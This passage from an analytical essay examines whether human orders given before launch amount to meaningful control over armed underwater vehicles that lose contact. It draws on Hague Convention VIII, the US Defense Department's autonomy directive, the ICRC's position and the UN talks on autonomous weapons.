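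The number of opportunities for error therefore depends far more on how long a weapon is deployed than on whether it can move. Circumstances can also change during a long deployment. UNIDIR raises the possibility that a conflict ends while a weapon is still waiting and out of contact, and warns that an unintended attack in a period of tension could start a wider conflict.

Mobility affects which ships the weapon meets. Ship traffic follows lanes, so planners can study the ships that pass a moored weapon, whereas a vehicle can leave quiet water and reach a ferry route a few hours later. The broader the weapon's target description, the more of those ships are at risk.

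UNIDIR asks whether Captor's limited mobility is one reason its deployment raised so little concern about human control. Limited mobility can be only part of the explanation. Contact mines barely move either, yet governments were regulating them by 1907. Homing torpedoes move fast but have caused little alarm about autonomy, probably because crews aim them at a target and the run ends within minutes.

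Captor's narrow range of targets seems at least as important. Few civilians travel in submerged submarines, so a weapon that really attacks only submarines endangers few of them, however long it waits. A moored weapon that waited as long but attacked any large ship would be much harder to justify.

The lack of protest against Captor may also have causes that have little to do with its design. Captor dates from the Cold War, decades before Human Rights Watch began its campaign against fully autonomous weapons in 2012. It resembles a mine, and people were used to mines. Underwater deployments are also hard to observe, and campaigners have no well-known case of a Captor sinking the wrong vessel to cite. It is impossible to separate these influences by looking at a single weapon, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that people considered the arrangement and found it acceptable.

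A navy that wanted to use Captor as a precedent for an armed vehicle would have to keep the features that made Captor comparatively easy to accept. The closest match would be a vehicle that stayed in a small area and could attack only submarines. A vehicle that roamed for weeks with permission to attack surface ships would share little with Captor except that both fire with no person present.

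## Whether orders given before launch count as human control

A navy could defend the use of an armed underwater vehicle that is out of contact by claiming that only the machine can decide when to fire. It could also claim that people control the attack through the orders they gave before launch. These defences are hard to reconcile, because under the second, people have already made the decision that the first leaves to the machine.

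### The argument from lost contact

Turner (2021) argues in *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels* that an underwater vehicle has to make its own decisions because the connection to a human operator "becomes impossible to maintain" below the surface. Turner, a Canadian naval officer, wrote the paper as a student at a military college, so it is only an example of the argument. He would program the rules of engagement into the vehicle, and he expects the result to be better than human judgement because emotion and peer pressure can't affect it.

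Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. For part of the mission, the vehicle has no link to its operator.
2. The mission requires decisions during that gap.
3. Nobody outside the vehicle can make them, so its software must.
4. Whether to fire is one of those decisions.
5. The software must therefore decide whether to fire.

Step 1 is often true, although sometimes only because a commander has ordered silence. Steps 2 and 3 are true of steering and avoiding the seabed, but step 4 doesn't follow. A vehicle that surveys the seabed for a month makes thousands of decisions out of contact, none of them about firing. The argument needs a further premise, that the mission requires the vehicle to be able to fire without contact. A commander's choice of mission makes that premise true, rather than any property of seawater.

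Letting a vehicle fire while it is out of contact may be reasonable, for instance if an important target would be gone before the next contact. But that is an argument about military value, which people can weigh against the risk and against other ways of doing the job. If they call firing by the machine unavoidable, they leave out that comparison.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), then both lawyers at the US Naval War College, make a more careful case in *Out of the Loop*. They point out that an enemy can jam a link, and that a weapon which depends on its operator stops working when the link is lost. They expect such pressures to lead the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions. That may be a good prediction, but it concerns the drawbacks of keeping a person in the loop, which a navy could still decide to accept.

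Some of Turner's own examples weaken the case that autonomy is necessary. He imagines armed vehicles that wait at the mouth of Kola Bay, near the base of Russia's Northern Fleet, and could do great damage "should the AUVs be activated". If a person activates them by signal, at least one message reaches them. He also notes that a vehicle without a crew does not have to fire back at an armed ship with civilians aboard, even if it is destroyed as a result.

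### Alternatives to firing without contact

The simplest alternative is to keep the weapons locked until a person approves an attack. The vehicle can still follow a ship, record it and report later, though it will miss many chances to attack passing targets. It may still have some military value. Turner observes that the mere possibility of such vehicles would complicate an enemy's planning, and an enemy that doesn't know their orders can't assume they will hold fire.

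The vehicle could also surface to request a decision from its operator. If it detects a ship travelling at 15 knots, takes ten minutes to climb, and waits five more while the operator studies the report and decides, the ship will have moved 3.75 nautical miles. A long-range torpedo could still cover that distance, so the delay is tolerable in some cases. The greater drawback is that surfacing may reveal the vehicle.

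Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, consider what precautions a navy should require of an unmanned submersible before it attacks. They suggest that, because no crew is at risk, people might require it to surface, launch sensor buoys, use active sonar (which sends out pulses that an enemy can hear) or wait for authorisation. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make any fully autonomous attack unethical. They reply that it may be unreasonable to demand a precaution that would probably destroy the vehicle, and that friendly forces may be relying on it. The second reply is weightier because it concerns lives, but it applies only when somebody depends on the vehicle.

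They also discuss a compromise in which the vehicle consults a supervisor only when the risk of attacking the wrong target passes a set threshold, so it would surface less often. But as they point out, estimating that risk may be no easier than identifying the target. For example, if the classifier confidently labeled a ferry as a warship, the vehicle would not consult the supervisor.

Another option is to have the vehicle attack only a target that people chose beforehand, such as a submarine at a known berth. This is harder with a particular ship at sea, because the vehicle may not be able to tell it from others of its class. Even when people have chosen a specific target, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would want an operator to confirm before the attack that no change in circumstances has made it unlawful.

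A submarine crew could also stay within acoustic range and send approval in seconds, but only where the navy is willing to send a crew.

A navy could also combine some of these measures. The vehicle might leave port with its weapons locked and listen for a low-frequency broadcast that unlocks them for a fixed time. The person who sends the broadcast can't see what is in front of the vehicle, but they would have judged an attack warranted hours earlier rather than weeks earlier. All of these options give up some range, stealth or chances to attack. Since these options exist, lost contact alone can't justify letting software decide to fire.

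### Prior orders as a form of control

Nobody can step in during the attack, but the better defence is that this isn't necessary, because the vehicle is applying a decision that a person made before launch. That person sets the area, the time and the type of target, for instance any submerged enemy submarine inside a ten-mile box until noon tomorrow.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people still exercise judgement in such a case, but earlier. Someone decides how much doubt about a target is tolerable and turns that decision into a number in the software. If the sensors leave more doubt than that, the weapon doesn't attack. A commander might tolerate very little doubt in a strait full of ferries and more in an empty part of the ocean.

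They place the "decisive juncture" at the moment the commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand the weapon's range and warhead, as well as the values that programmers built into it, and ideally could adjust those values. They therefore find it somewhat misleading to describe the human as out of the loop.

Much of this is right. A commander who picks a small area and a short time, and who knows the weapon well, strongly influences what it hits. But a doubt threshold is only as good as the software's estimate of its uncertainty, which tends to be poor for unfamiliar sounds. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect a weapon that reaches its limits either to disengage or to seek guidance from an operator, and a weapon that is out of contact can only disengage.

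They also concede that for underwater systems, the last opportunity for human judgement will most likely be the moment of launch. They accept too that the longer it is since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For example, a study of the normal pattern of life in a target area goes out of date as people change their habits. Their argument therefore supports relying on prior orders only for a limited time, although they don't say how long.

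### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes preparing such orders more thoroughly in an advance control directive. The idea is borrowed from medicine, where patients can sign an advance care directive about their treatment in case they later become unable to decide. An advance control directive would similarly record people's decisions beforehand for machines that are out of contact, or that work too fast or too slowly for a person to follow.

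A team would prepare it. The commander would go through the situations that the vehicle might meet, with help from lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. They would run a slow patrol at high speed in a simulator, so that weeks of mostly empty sea became a series of encounters that a person could judge while still paying attention. The directive would cover:

- the vehicle's abilities and weaknesses, and the conditions in which it may operate
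- the missions and limits that the commander authorises
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- the people responsible for each function
- the records that the vehicle must keep

At sea, the software would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and send its records to the commander once contact resumed.

Before signing the orders, the commander would at least have seen what they lead to in many simulated cases, which a box on a chart doesn't show. Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should set out the justification. She doesn't claim that the paperwork makes an attack acceptable.

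She acknowledges plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. But she argues that people can limit what a machine does far more than they can limit the course of an illness, so it may be possible to plan for a few of its functions. This is plausible for a vehicle confined to a small area, but less so for one that roams for two months, because unplanned situations would accumulate much as they do in a hospital.

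The analogy has other weaknesses. Patients first used these directives to refuse unwanted treatment, so the medical precedent supports orders that forbid an attack more than orders that permit one. A doctor or trusted relative also reads the patient's directive and can ask what the patient would have wanted, but no one can do this for a vehicle out of contact. Patients also decide about their own bodies. Devitt replies to part of this last objection that commanders run a risk too, since they may have to live with terrible results and answer for them. This is true, but the crew of the target ship still had no part in the agreement.

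### The comparison with a captain

In the age of sail, a government might send out a frigate with written orders and hear nothing for months, yet people still regarded the navy as under the government's control. Those who count orders given before launch as human control can argue that the same applies to an underwater vehicle.

Whether a government sends out a frigate or an uncrewed underwater vehicle, it gives orders, loses contact and can no longer change them. But the government that sent the frigate was passing the decision to fire to another person, who would be there when the time came. The naval tradition is therefore good evidence that headquarters needn't approve every shot, but not that a shot needs no person at all.

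Devitt writes that commanders have to obey orders but may interpret them and depart from a plan when they must. She cites the nineteenth-century Prussian general Moltke, who held that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force, and the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. She concludes that autonomous systems need to be agile as well. Yet she also writes that a system under an advance directive can't revise its decision or deviate from the actions that people authorised. Letting the software depart from the directive would weaken the directive's control, but without that freedom the software lacks the discretion that made it sensible to trust captains.

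Captains made bad mistakes without contact too. In June 1865 the Confederate raider Shenandoah was still burning American whaling ships in the Bering Sea, more than two months after the main Confederate army had surrendered. In August a passing British ship confirmed that the war was over. The captain, James Waddell, then put the guns below deck and sailed for Liverpool, although his orders had not mentioned this situation and nobody in authority had recalled him. He understood what the news meant for his orders, whereas an underwater vehicle could record the sound of the same ship and continue its mission without learning that the war had ended.

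Devitt also cites a legal analysis by Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who hold that a device remains under command even when far from its operator in space and time, provided an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for them. This test is useful for deciding who is in command, but it is fairly easy to pass. An officer who lays a minefield might pass it, even though that officer can't stop the mines from hitting a hospital ship.

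### What prior orders leave out

Controlling something usually involves checking what it is doing, changing its instructions when the facts change and calling it back. People who gave a weapon its orders before launch can do none of this once they lose contact with it. But a soldier can't do these things with a bullet either, and few people would deny that the soldier controls an aimed shot, so the loss of contact can't by itself rule out human control. The difference between the two cases must lie partly in how much can change before the weapon strikes.

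Sparrow and Lucas use the example of surrender. They write that if an enemy warship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, the loss of the ship is a tragedy but not a crime, whereas firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. An armed vehicle could be classed as a weapon, like the torpedo, or as a vessel, like the submarine. If it is a weapon, it is enough that the officer who sent it did not know of any surrender. If it is a vessel, it must be able to recognise a surrender itself.

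They leave open which description fits, but add that a delay of days instead of hours between launch and attack might reduce confidence in the weapon even if everyone agreed on the description. The length of the delay seems a better guide than the name, because the sailors on a surrendering ship are in the same danger whatever the weapon is called, and a longer delay leaves more time for them to surrender without word of it reaching the weapon.

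Amoroso and Tamburrini set a stricter standard, with three roles for the human. As "fail-safe actor", a person catches errors that the machine's own safeguards miss. As "accountability attractor", the person has enough control for others to fairly hold them responsible. As "moral agency enactor", the person makes sure that a moral agent, not an artefact, takes decisions about people's lives. A commander who gives orders before launch may fill the second role and can try to fill the third, but can't act as a fail-safe during the attack.

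They therefore reject the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders can exercise sufficient human control at the planning stage. They think this may work for known targets that planners can map in advance, but it works much less well for targets that appear later, and it leaves the weapon unrestrained after release. They also consider limits on area and time, which they call "boxed autonomy", insufficient unless they are tight enough to reliably trace each targeting decision to a person.

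Amoroso and Tamburrini's discussion of the British Brimstone missile shows where they would draw the line on whether orders given before launch count as human control. If a pilot fires a salvo at a particular column of tanks, the pilot has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. In one mode, Brimstone instead searches for targets within a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they find that a link is missing between the operator's decision and the target. They add that the original version, which had only the autonomous mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. An underwater vehicle that is out of contact has a larger area to search than Brimstone and much more time to search it.

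They explain why this matters with a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Roughly, a commander controls an outcome if giving an order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and not giving the order would prevent it. Suppose the intended outcome is to sink an enemy warship in wartime. Over two months, the vehicle might encounter a ceasefire, a change of alliances or a neutral navy's ship of the same class. An order that gives the intended result in an ordinary week of the war could cause a disaster in any of these situations.

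Amoroso and Tamburrini would still require a person to approve each attack on crewed vessels on the high seas, even far from any civilians. That would seem to rule out Captor, a moored torpedo in use since 1979. Either navies have been wrong about Captor for decades or the rule is somewhat too strict. They also don't say how tight the limits on area and time must be. The contact interval offers one way to make the disagreement more definite.

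### A war that ends while the weapon is submerged

UNIDIR describes a conflict that ends while an underwater vehicle is on a long silent mission. The case is a good test because the vehicle can work perfectly and still do something nobody wants. Suppose its orders are to attack one country's warships in a certain area. If a peace agreement takes effect at a random moment between two contacts, and the vehicle still has a torpedo, nobody can tell it to stop until the next contact.

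UNIDIR gives no figures for this case, so the numbers here rest on an assumption, that one of those warships comes within reach every ten days on average, in peace as in war. If the news takes s days to arrive, the chance that at least one ship comes within reach first is 1 − e^(−rs), where r is 0.1 ships a day. Averaging over every possible delay from zero to the full contact interval T gives

chance of an attack after the war = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

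The last column of the table adds a rule that locks the weapon 24 hours after each contact.

| Contact interval | Average wait for the news | Chance of an attack after the war | Chance if the weapon locks after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 14% | 1.6% |
| 60 days | 30 days | 83% | 0.08% |

If an underwater vehicle makes contact every hour, orders given before launch work about as well as they do for a long-range torpedo. An attack half an hour after peace took effect would be terrible, but it would resemble the sinking of a ship that surrendered while a torpedo was already running. Governments can avoid this by agreeing on the terms a day ahead, since the vehicle would then make contact about 24 times before the fighting had to stop.

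If the vehicle makes contact only every three days, a day's notice reaches it in time only one time in three. Whether the orders still count as control then depends on the political situation. In the middle of a war with no talks under way, a commander could say with some confidence that the enemy would still be the enemy three days later. Once negotiations have begun, the commander no longer has that confidence and should shorten the interval between contacts or lock the weapon.

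With 60 days between contacts, a day's notice reaches the vehicle in time only once in 60 cases, and an attack after the war is more likely than not. The officer who launched it would have had to predict two months of diplomacy. Sparrow and Lucas say that it would be unethical to attack a large enemy garrison that posed no immediate threat if the attacker knew that the enemy had agreed to surrender the next day. Here, unlike with the torpedo, people on the weapon's own side would know for weeks that any attack would be wrong but would be unable to prevent it. The orders given before launch may explain why such an attack happened, but it is hard to call them control over it.

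Sparrow and Lucas argue that autonomous weapons must be able to make themselves harmless on instruction or after a set period. The last column shows how much the set period helps, but also that a vehicle with a 60-day interval would be armed for only one day in 60, which removes most of the reason for sending it. A navy could keep the weapon unlocked by broadcasting a renewal each day. This is safer than relying on a broadcast to recall it, because a lost broadcast would lock the weapon instead of leaving it armed. However, an enemy could then disarm the vehicle by jamming the broadcast, which navies may well dislike.

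An expiry time makes the orders lapse before the commander's knowledge is very old, but it doesn't protect against changes within the 24 hours or against a ship that the classifier mislabels in the first minute. Orders given before launch seem to count as control, in a limited sense, if they expire soon and cover only a small area and a narrowly defined target, but not if they have no expiry date.

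### Who would answer for the attack

Suppose the vehicle with the 60-day interval sinks a warship three weeks after the peace. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that someone can still be responsible when no person is present at the moment of attack, because people programmed the weapon and decided to launch it. Anyone who programmed it to commit war crimes would be responsible for them. An operator who sent a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where they mix would also be responsible, as would a commander who ordered the attack or knew of it and failed to stop it.

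In those examples somebody knew, or should have known, that something was wrong. In the case where the war had ended, the officer expected the fighting to continue, the software did what its programmers intended, and the government would have recalled the vehicle if it could. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that everyone in such a chain could point to the limits of their role or of what they could foresee. Criminal responsibility normally requires intent or knowledge, so the result might look like a crime even though nobody was criminally responsible. A state could still agree to pay for the damage regardless of who was at fault, but Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that compensation doesn't replace punishment, which both condemns the act and repairs some of the harm.

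Their worry seems strongest for bizarre software errors that no test revealed. The case where the war has ended is different, because anyone can foresee that a war might end within two months. Whoever approved a 60-day order with no expiry accepted that risk, and the decision would be hard to defend as reasonable under Schmitt and Thurnher's own argument about elapsed time. It is less certain whether the decision would be a crime.

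An advance control directive would make it easier to identify the person responsible, because it records who authorised what. Devitt adds that senior commanders should understand each directive under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. But the person who signs a directive can also be wrongly blamed. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information did not decide freely enough to be morally responsible, and she borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed for a system they could barely influence. This could happen to a junior officer who signs a long directive about software that nobody has properly explained.

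Even if someone is to blame for an attack, that doesn't show that anyone controlled it. A driver who falls asleep and crashes is responsible because he gave up control of the car when he shouldn't have. An officer who launches a weapon that nobody can recall may be responsible in the same way.

UNIDIR asks whether an accidental attack would cause more tension because the weapon was acting autonomously. After the sinking, the government that launched the vehicle would also have to persuade its former enemy that nobody had ordered an attack in peacetime. Its best evidence would be the vehicle's log, which might not reach the surface for another month.

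## What law and policy require when contact is lost

In 1907, governments agreed that unanchored contact mines had to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. No treaty sets a similar deadline for an armed underwater vehicle. The US military has a detailed public policy on autonomous weapons, and governments at the United Nations are still debating whether to write binding rules for them.

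### The 1907 rules on mines and torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII deals with mines that explode on contact. Its first article, which the State Department reproduces in its historical documents, forbids navies to:

- lay unanchored contact mines, unless these disarm themselves within an hour of the moment when the person laying them "ceases to control them"
- lay anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
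- use torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark

The convention allows for loss of control and limits the danger afterwards, without requiring that anyone be able to recall a weapon. The strict deadline applies to drifting mines. An anchored mine may stay armed while it stays where it was laid, although Article 3 calls for navies to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time.

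An armed vehicle out of contact resembles a drifting mine because it moves and nobody controls it. Suppose it had to lock its weapons an hour after its last contact. If one enemy warship comes within reach every ten days, as in the example of the war that ends, the chance that one does so during that hour is about 0.4%. The rule would therefore prevent almost all attacks after a peace agreement, but also almost all the attacks that the navy wanted. The meaning of "control" would also be a problem. If every short acoustic message restarted the clock, an operator who saw nothing of the vehicle's surroundings could keep it armed for months.

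The one-hour rule doesn't apply to such a vehicle. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a law article, finds that the convention is strictly relevant only to automatic contact mines. That excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure. It also excludes Captor, although its torpedo must still become harmless if it misses. It is debatable when a homing torpedo has missed, because it may turn round and search again. The drafters had in mind torpedoes that ran past their targets and kept going.

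According to the same article, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, partly because it applies only if every country fighting is a party. The United States ratified it in 1909, as the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) records, and China joined in 1917. But the entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, titled *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, lists Argentina, Bolivia and Chile as signatories but gives no ratification dates for them.

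The convention has nevertheless influenced customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and regard them as obligatory, so a navy can't simply dismiss it as obsolete. It offers weak legal support for holding a navy to exactly one hour for an underwater vehicle, but it is a reasonable precedent for some time limit.

### Weapon or vessel

The rule on torpedoes would cover an unmanned vehicle only if the vehicle itself counts as a torpedo. A vehicle that carries a warhead into its target looks like a slow torpedo, but one that launches a torpedo, as Excalibur did, looks more like a submarine, and the rule would then cover only the torpedo. Sparrow and Lucas drew a similar distinction about surrender, which a vessel has to recognise but a torpedo does not.

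The label also affects who may attack. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships may carry out attacks at sea. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commander, who must be a commissioned officer, and its crew, who must be under military discipline. An unmanned vehicle has neither aboard. Some lawyers would count a distant commander and operators, but they would then have to explain whether the vehicle remains a warship during a month without contact. If the vehicle is only a weapon, this problem does not arise, because the attacker is the ship or command that sent it.

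A navy may prefer to call its vehicle a warship when someone seizes it, since other states may not board or capture a warship in peacetime. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an unarmed US underwater glider from the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back, and China returned it within days. A government that claims immunity for a captured vehicle will find it harder to argue, after a mistaken attack, that the same vehicle was just a long-range torpedo.

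Some duties apply under either label. "Submarines and other underwater vehicles" must travel on the surface and show their flag when using the right of innocent passage through another country's territorial sea. The people who plan an attack must also follow the law of armed conflict.

The law of armed conflict includes a duty to take precautions, set out in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Planners must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes from what states do and say that this duty does not currently require human judgement in selecting and attacking targets.

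If that is right, an attack by a vehicle out of contact is not unlawful just because nobody could have stopped it. But the duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply when contact is lost, because nothing can "become apparent" to a person who receives no information. The law may therefore require more careful planning. A commander who could have set an expiry time or scheduled a contact without much harm to the mission would struggle to show that these precautions were not feasible.

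### The US clause on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems included a rule for lost contact with unmanned platforms. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon aboard such a platform must not "autonomously select and engage" a target that an authorised human operator has not already selected.

The clause stops a vehicle that loses contact from choosing a new target, but not from attacking one that an operator has already selected. If an operator selects an enemy submarine at its pier and the link fails an hour later, the vehicle may still sink that submarine. The clause also sets no time limit on the selection, so it would be just as valid a month later.

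The ban did not cover autonomous weapons, since these select their own targets whether or not the link works. A semi-autonomous weapon that didn't comply could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version of the directive drops the clause but keeps parts of its effect elsewhere. The Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and it exempts such a weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. A vehicle whose software starts hunting for targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, that the wording about modes is new.

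However, the department gave up an explicit design rule. The old clause specified what the weapon must not do after the link failed, while the 2023 definition depends on what people intend. Suppose that a vehicle meant to attack one ship loses contact, and a software fault makes it attack another. Its design would have broken the 2012 rule, but under the 2023 text it is a semi-autonomous weapon that failed, and the question is whether the department had reduced the risk of such failures to an acceptable level. The directive states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which the department could reach by never engaging targets.

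A broader rule now partly covers lost contact. Testing, training and procedures must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with its commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A vehicle out of contact can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement. The area limit is new, and Scharre concludes from it that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the wording is softer than in the 2012 text, which said that these measures would "ensure" such behaviour.

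The directive sets no maximum area or duration. An order to hunt submarines across a whole sea for 60 days limits both, so the weapon would comply with the directive if the commander intended those limits.

### Reviews and exemptions

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). When the Defense Department released the 2023 version of its directive on these weapons, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

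The policy requires approval at two points for most autonomous weapons. Before formal development, the department's heads of policy and of research must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. They have to verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that it accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

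Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires tests showing that people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in good time. This requirement suits underwater weapons poorly, because a software fix written in an afternoon might not reach a vehicle on a 60-day silent patrol for two months. The directive doesn't specify whether that counts as timely.

The exemptions matter as much as the reviews:

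- **Semi-autonomous weapons** need no senior review if they have no autonomous mode.
- **Supervised defences** are exempt if they protect crewed ships or bases and attack only equipment, not people. The 2023 version extends this to defending unmanned vessels.
- **Mines** fall outside the directive altogether.

Scharre notes that the exemption for defending unmanned vessels is oddly looser than the one for crewed ships, because it isn't limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. A submerged vehicle still could not rely on it to shoot back while out of contact. The exemption requires operator supervision, and a weapon that nobody can stop once the link fails probably doesn't meet the directive's definition of supervision.

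The exemption for mines is a bigger gap. A moored torpedo that the department calls a mine, such as Hammerhead, needs no review under this directive, while a vehicle waiting in the same place with the same torpedo and target list would need two reviews. The moored weapon is more predictable, which partly justifies treating them differently. But if the vehicle sits on the seabed for its whole mission, the two differ mostly in name.

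The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now tell Congress about each waiver and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

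### The update ordered in 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. News searches since then have found no reissued directive, though the department could have issued one with little publicity. By law it must describe and explain any change to Congress within 30 days, so the defence committees would learn of even a quiet revision.

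It is therefore unknown whether a new version would bring back the lost-communications clause. The memorandum could support either outcome. It requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is controllable, which it defines as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that is out of contact, so a strict reading would demand more than the 2012 clause did. Yet the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers". The definition also ends with "as needed", which leaves considerable room for interpretation.

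The department's later announcements are mostly about speed. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a planned command that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes and start operating by October 2027. This reveals little about lost links, but it suggests that the pressure on any new policy text would come from the push for speed.

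A Senate bill, S. 4697, would as introduced (GovInfo) write a definition of semi-autonomous weapons into law. It covers weapons intended to engage only targets "previously selected by a human operator". This is close to the directive's definition, but the department could not change it without Congress, as it can the directive.

### The Red Cross and Chinese criteria

The ICRC would go much further than US policy. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it asked that, besides limits on target, area and time, people supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that in November 2026 the ICRC again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest.

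The hardest part of the standard to meet is "in time." In the earlier example of a torpedo that takes 194 seconds to arrive, an operator with an acoustic modem could receive a short report and still meet the standard, at least if it requires only a stop order, but an operator who hears from the vehicle every 12 hours could not.

China proposed a different test in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. It listed five characteristics of the weapons that it thought the talks should address:

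- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn and change in ways that exceed human expectations.

Read literally, the definition covers only weapons that meet all five criteria, and probably no navy would want one. A state could therefore support a ban on such weapons and still build nearly any weapon it liked. The termination criterion is more interesting on its own, because many underwater weapons meet it.

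The Chinese wording differs from the ICRC's standard on timing. A vehicle that surfaces once a month can be stopped eventually, so its owner could say that termination is possible. The owner of a vehicle whose acoustic receiver can pick up a recall order only in good conditions could say the same. A built-in timer is harder to classify, because it ends the mission but nobody can end it sooner if circumstances change. The ICRC's wording rules out all three if they leave people unable to stop a particular attack, while the Chinese wording could allow any of them.

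### The rules applied to three weapons

Three cases show the differences. The first is a Captor-type moored torpedo. The other two are armed vehicles out of contact, one sent to attack a particular submarine at its berth and the other to hunt for any submarine with a listed signature. The entries for China are based only on the termination criterion.

| Rule | Moored torpedo | Vehicle with a preselected target | Vehicle hunting by signature |
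|---|---|---|---|
| Hague VIII | Not a contact mine, but its torpedo must become harmless after a miss | The same for any torpedo it fires | The same for any torpedo it fires |
| US clause of 2012 | No effect on mines | It may finish the attack | A semi-autonomous weapon may not start doing this when the link fails, unless senior officials approve |
| US directive of 2023 | Exempt as a mine | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Autonomous, so two senior reviews and limits on time and area |
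| ICRC | Fails, because nobody can intervene | Probably outside the rule | Fails while out of contact |
| China | Nobody can terminate it | Nobody can terminate it until the next contact | Nobody can terminate it until the next contact |

The US rules restrict the vehicle with a preselected target the least, and the ICRC's probably do too. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its sensors match a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, but an operator who picks one submarine at one pier does. China's criterion is the exception because it depends on whether people can stop the weapon, not on who chose the target.

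This mild treatment assumes that the operator's selection still applies when the vehicle arrives. If an operator selects a flotilla in harbour and it sails before the attack, a vehicle that then searches for the ships one by one belongs in the last column of the table, not the middle one. Just Security adds that if drones sent after a scattered tank formation broke the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. The directive could settle much of this by stating how long a selection lasts.

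US policy requires officials to be satisfied with the hunting vehicle before its mission begins. The ICRC also calls for people to be able to intervene during the mission, a demand that no amount of testing would satisfy.

The moored torpedo is a difficult case for all of these rules. The US directive doesn't cover it because it is called a mine, while the ICRC's standard and Amoroso and Tamburrini's would both prohibit it. A rule against unsupervised attacks could make an exception for weapons that stay in place and attack only submarines, but campaigners may fear that this would lead to other exceptions.

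### The UN talks of 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

The experts agreed in their 2023 report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are relevant to lost contact because people can set them all before launch. Under drafts from 2025, weapons should be subject to human judgement and control appropriate to the context, which leaves open whether the control has to continue after launch. A navy could argue that careful orders provide all the control that is appropriate for a submerged vehicle. The ICRC could answer that people shouldn't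 send such a weapon where they can't supervise it.

The group finished its mandate in September 2026 with a report that sets out "elements for an instrument". In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) said these elements could serve as the basis for a new treaty. The three organisations wanted the existing treaty's five-yearly Review Conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

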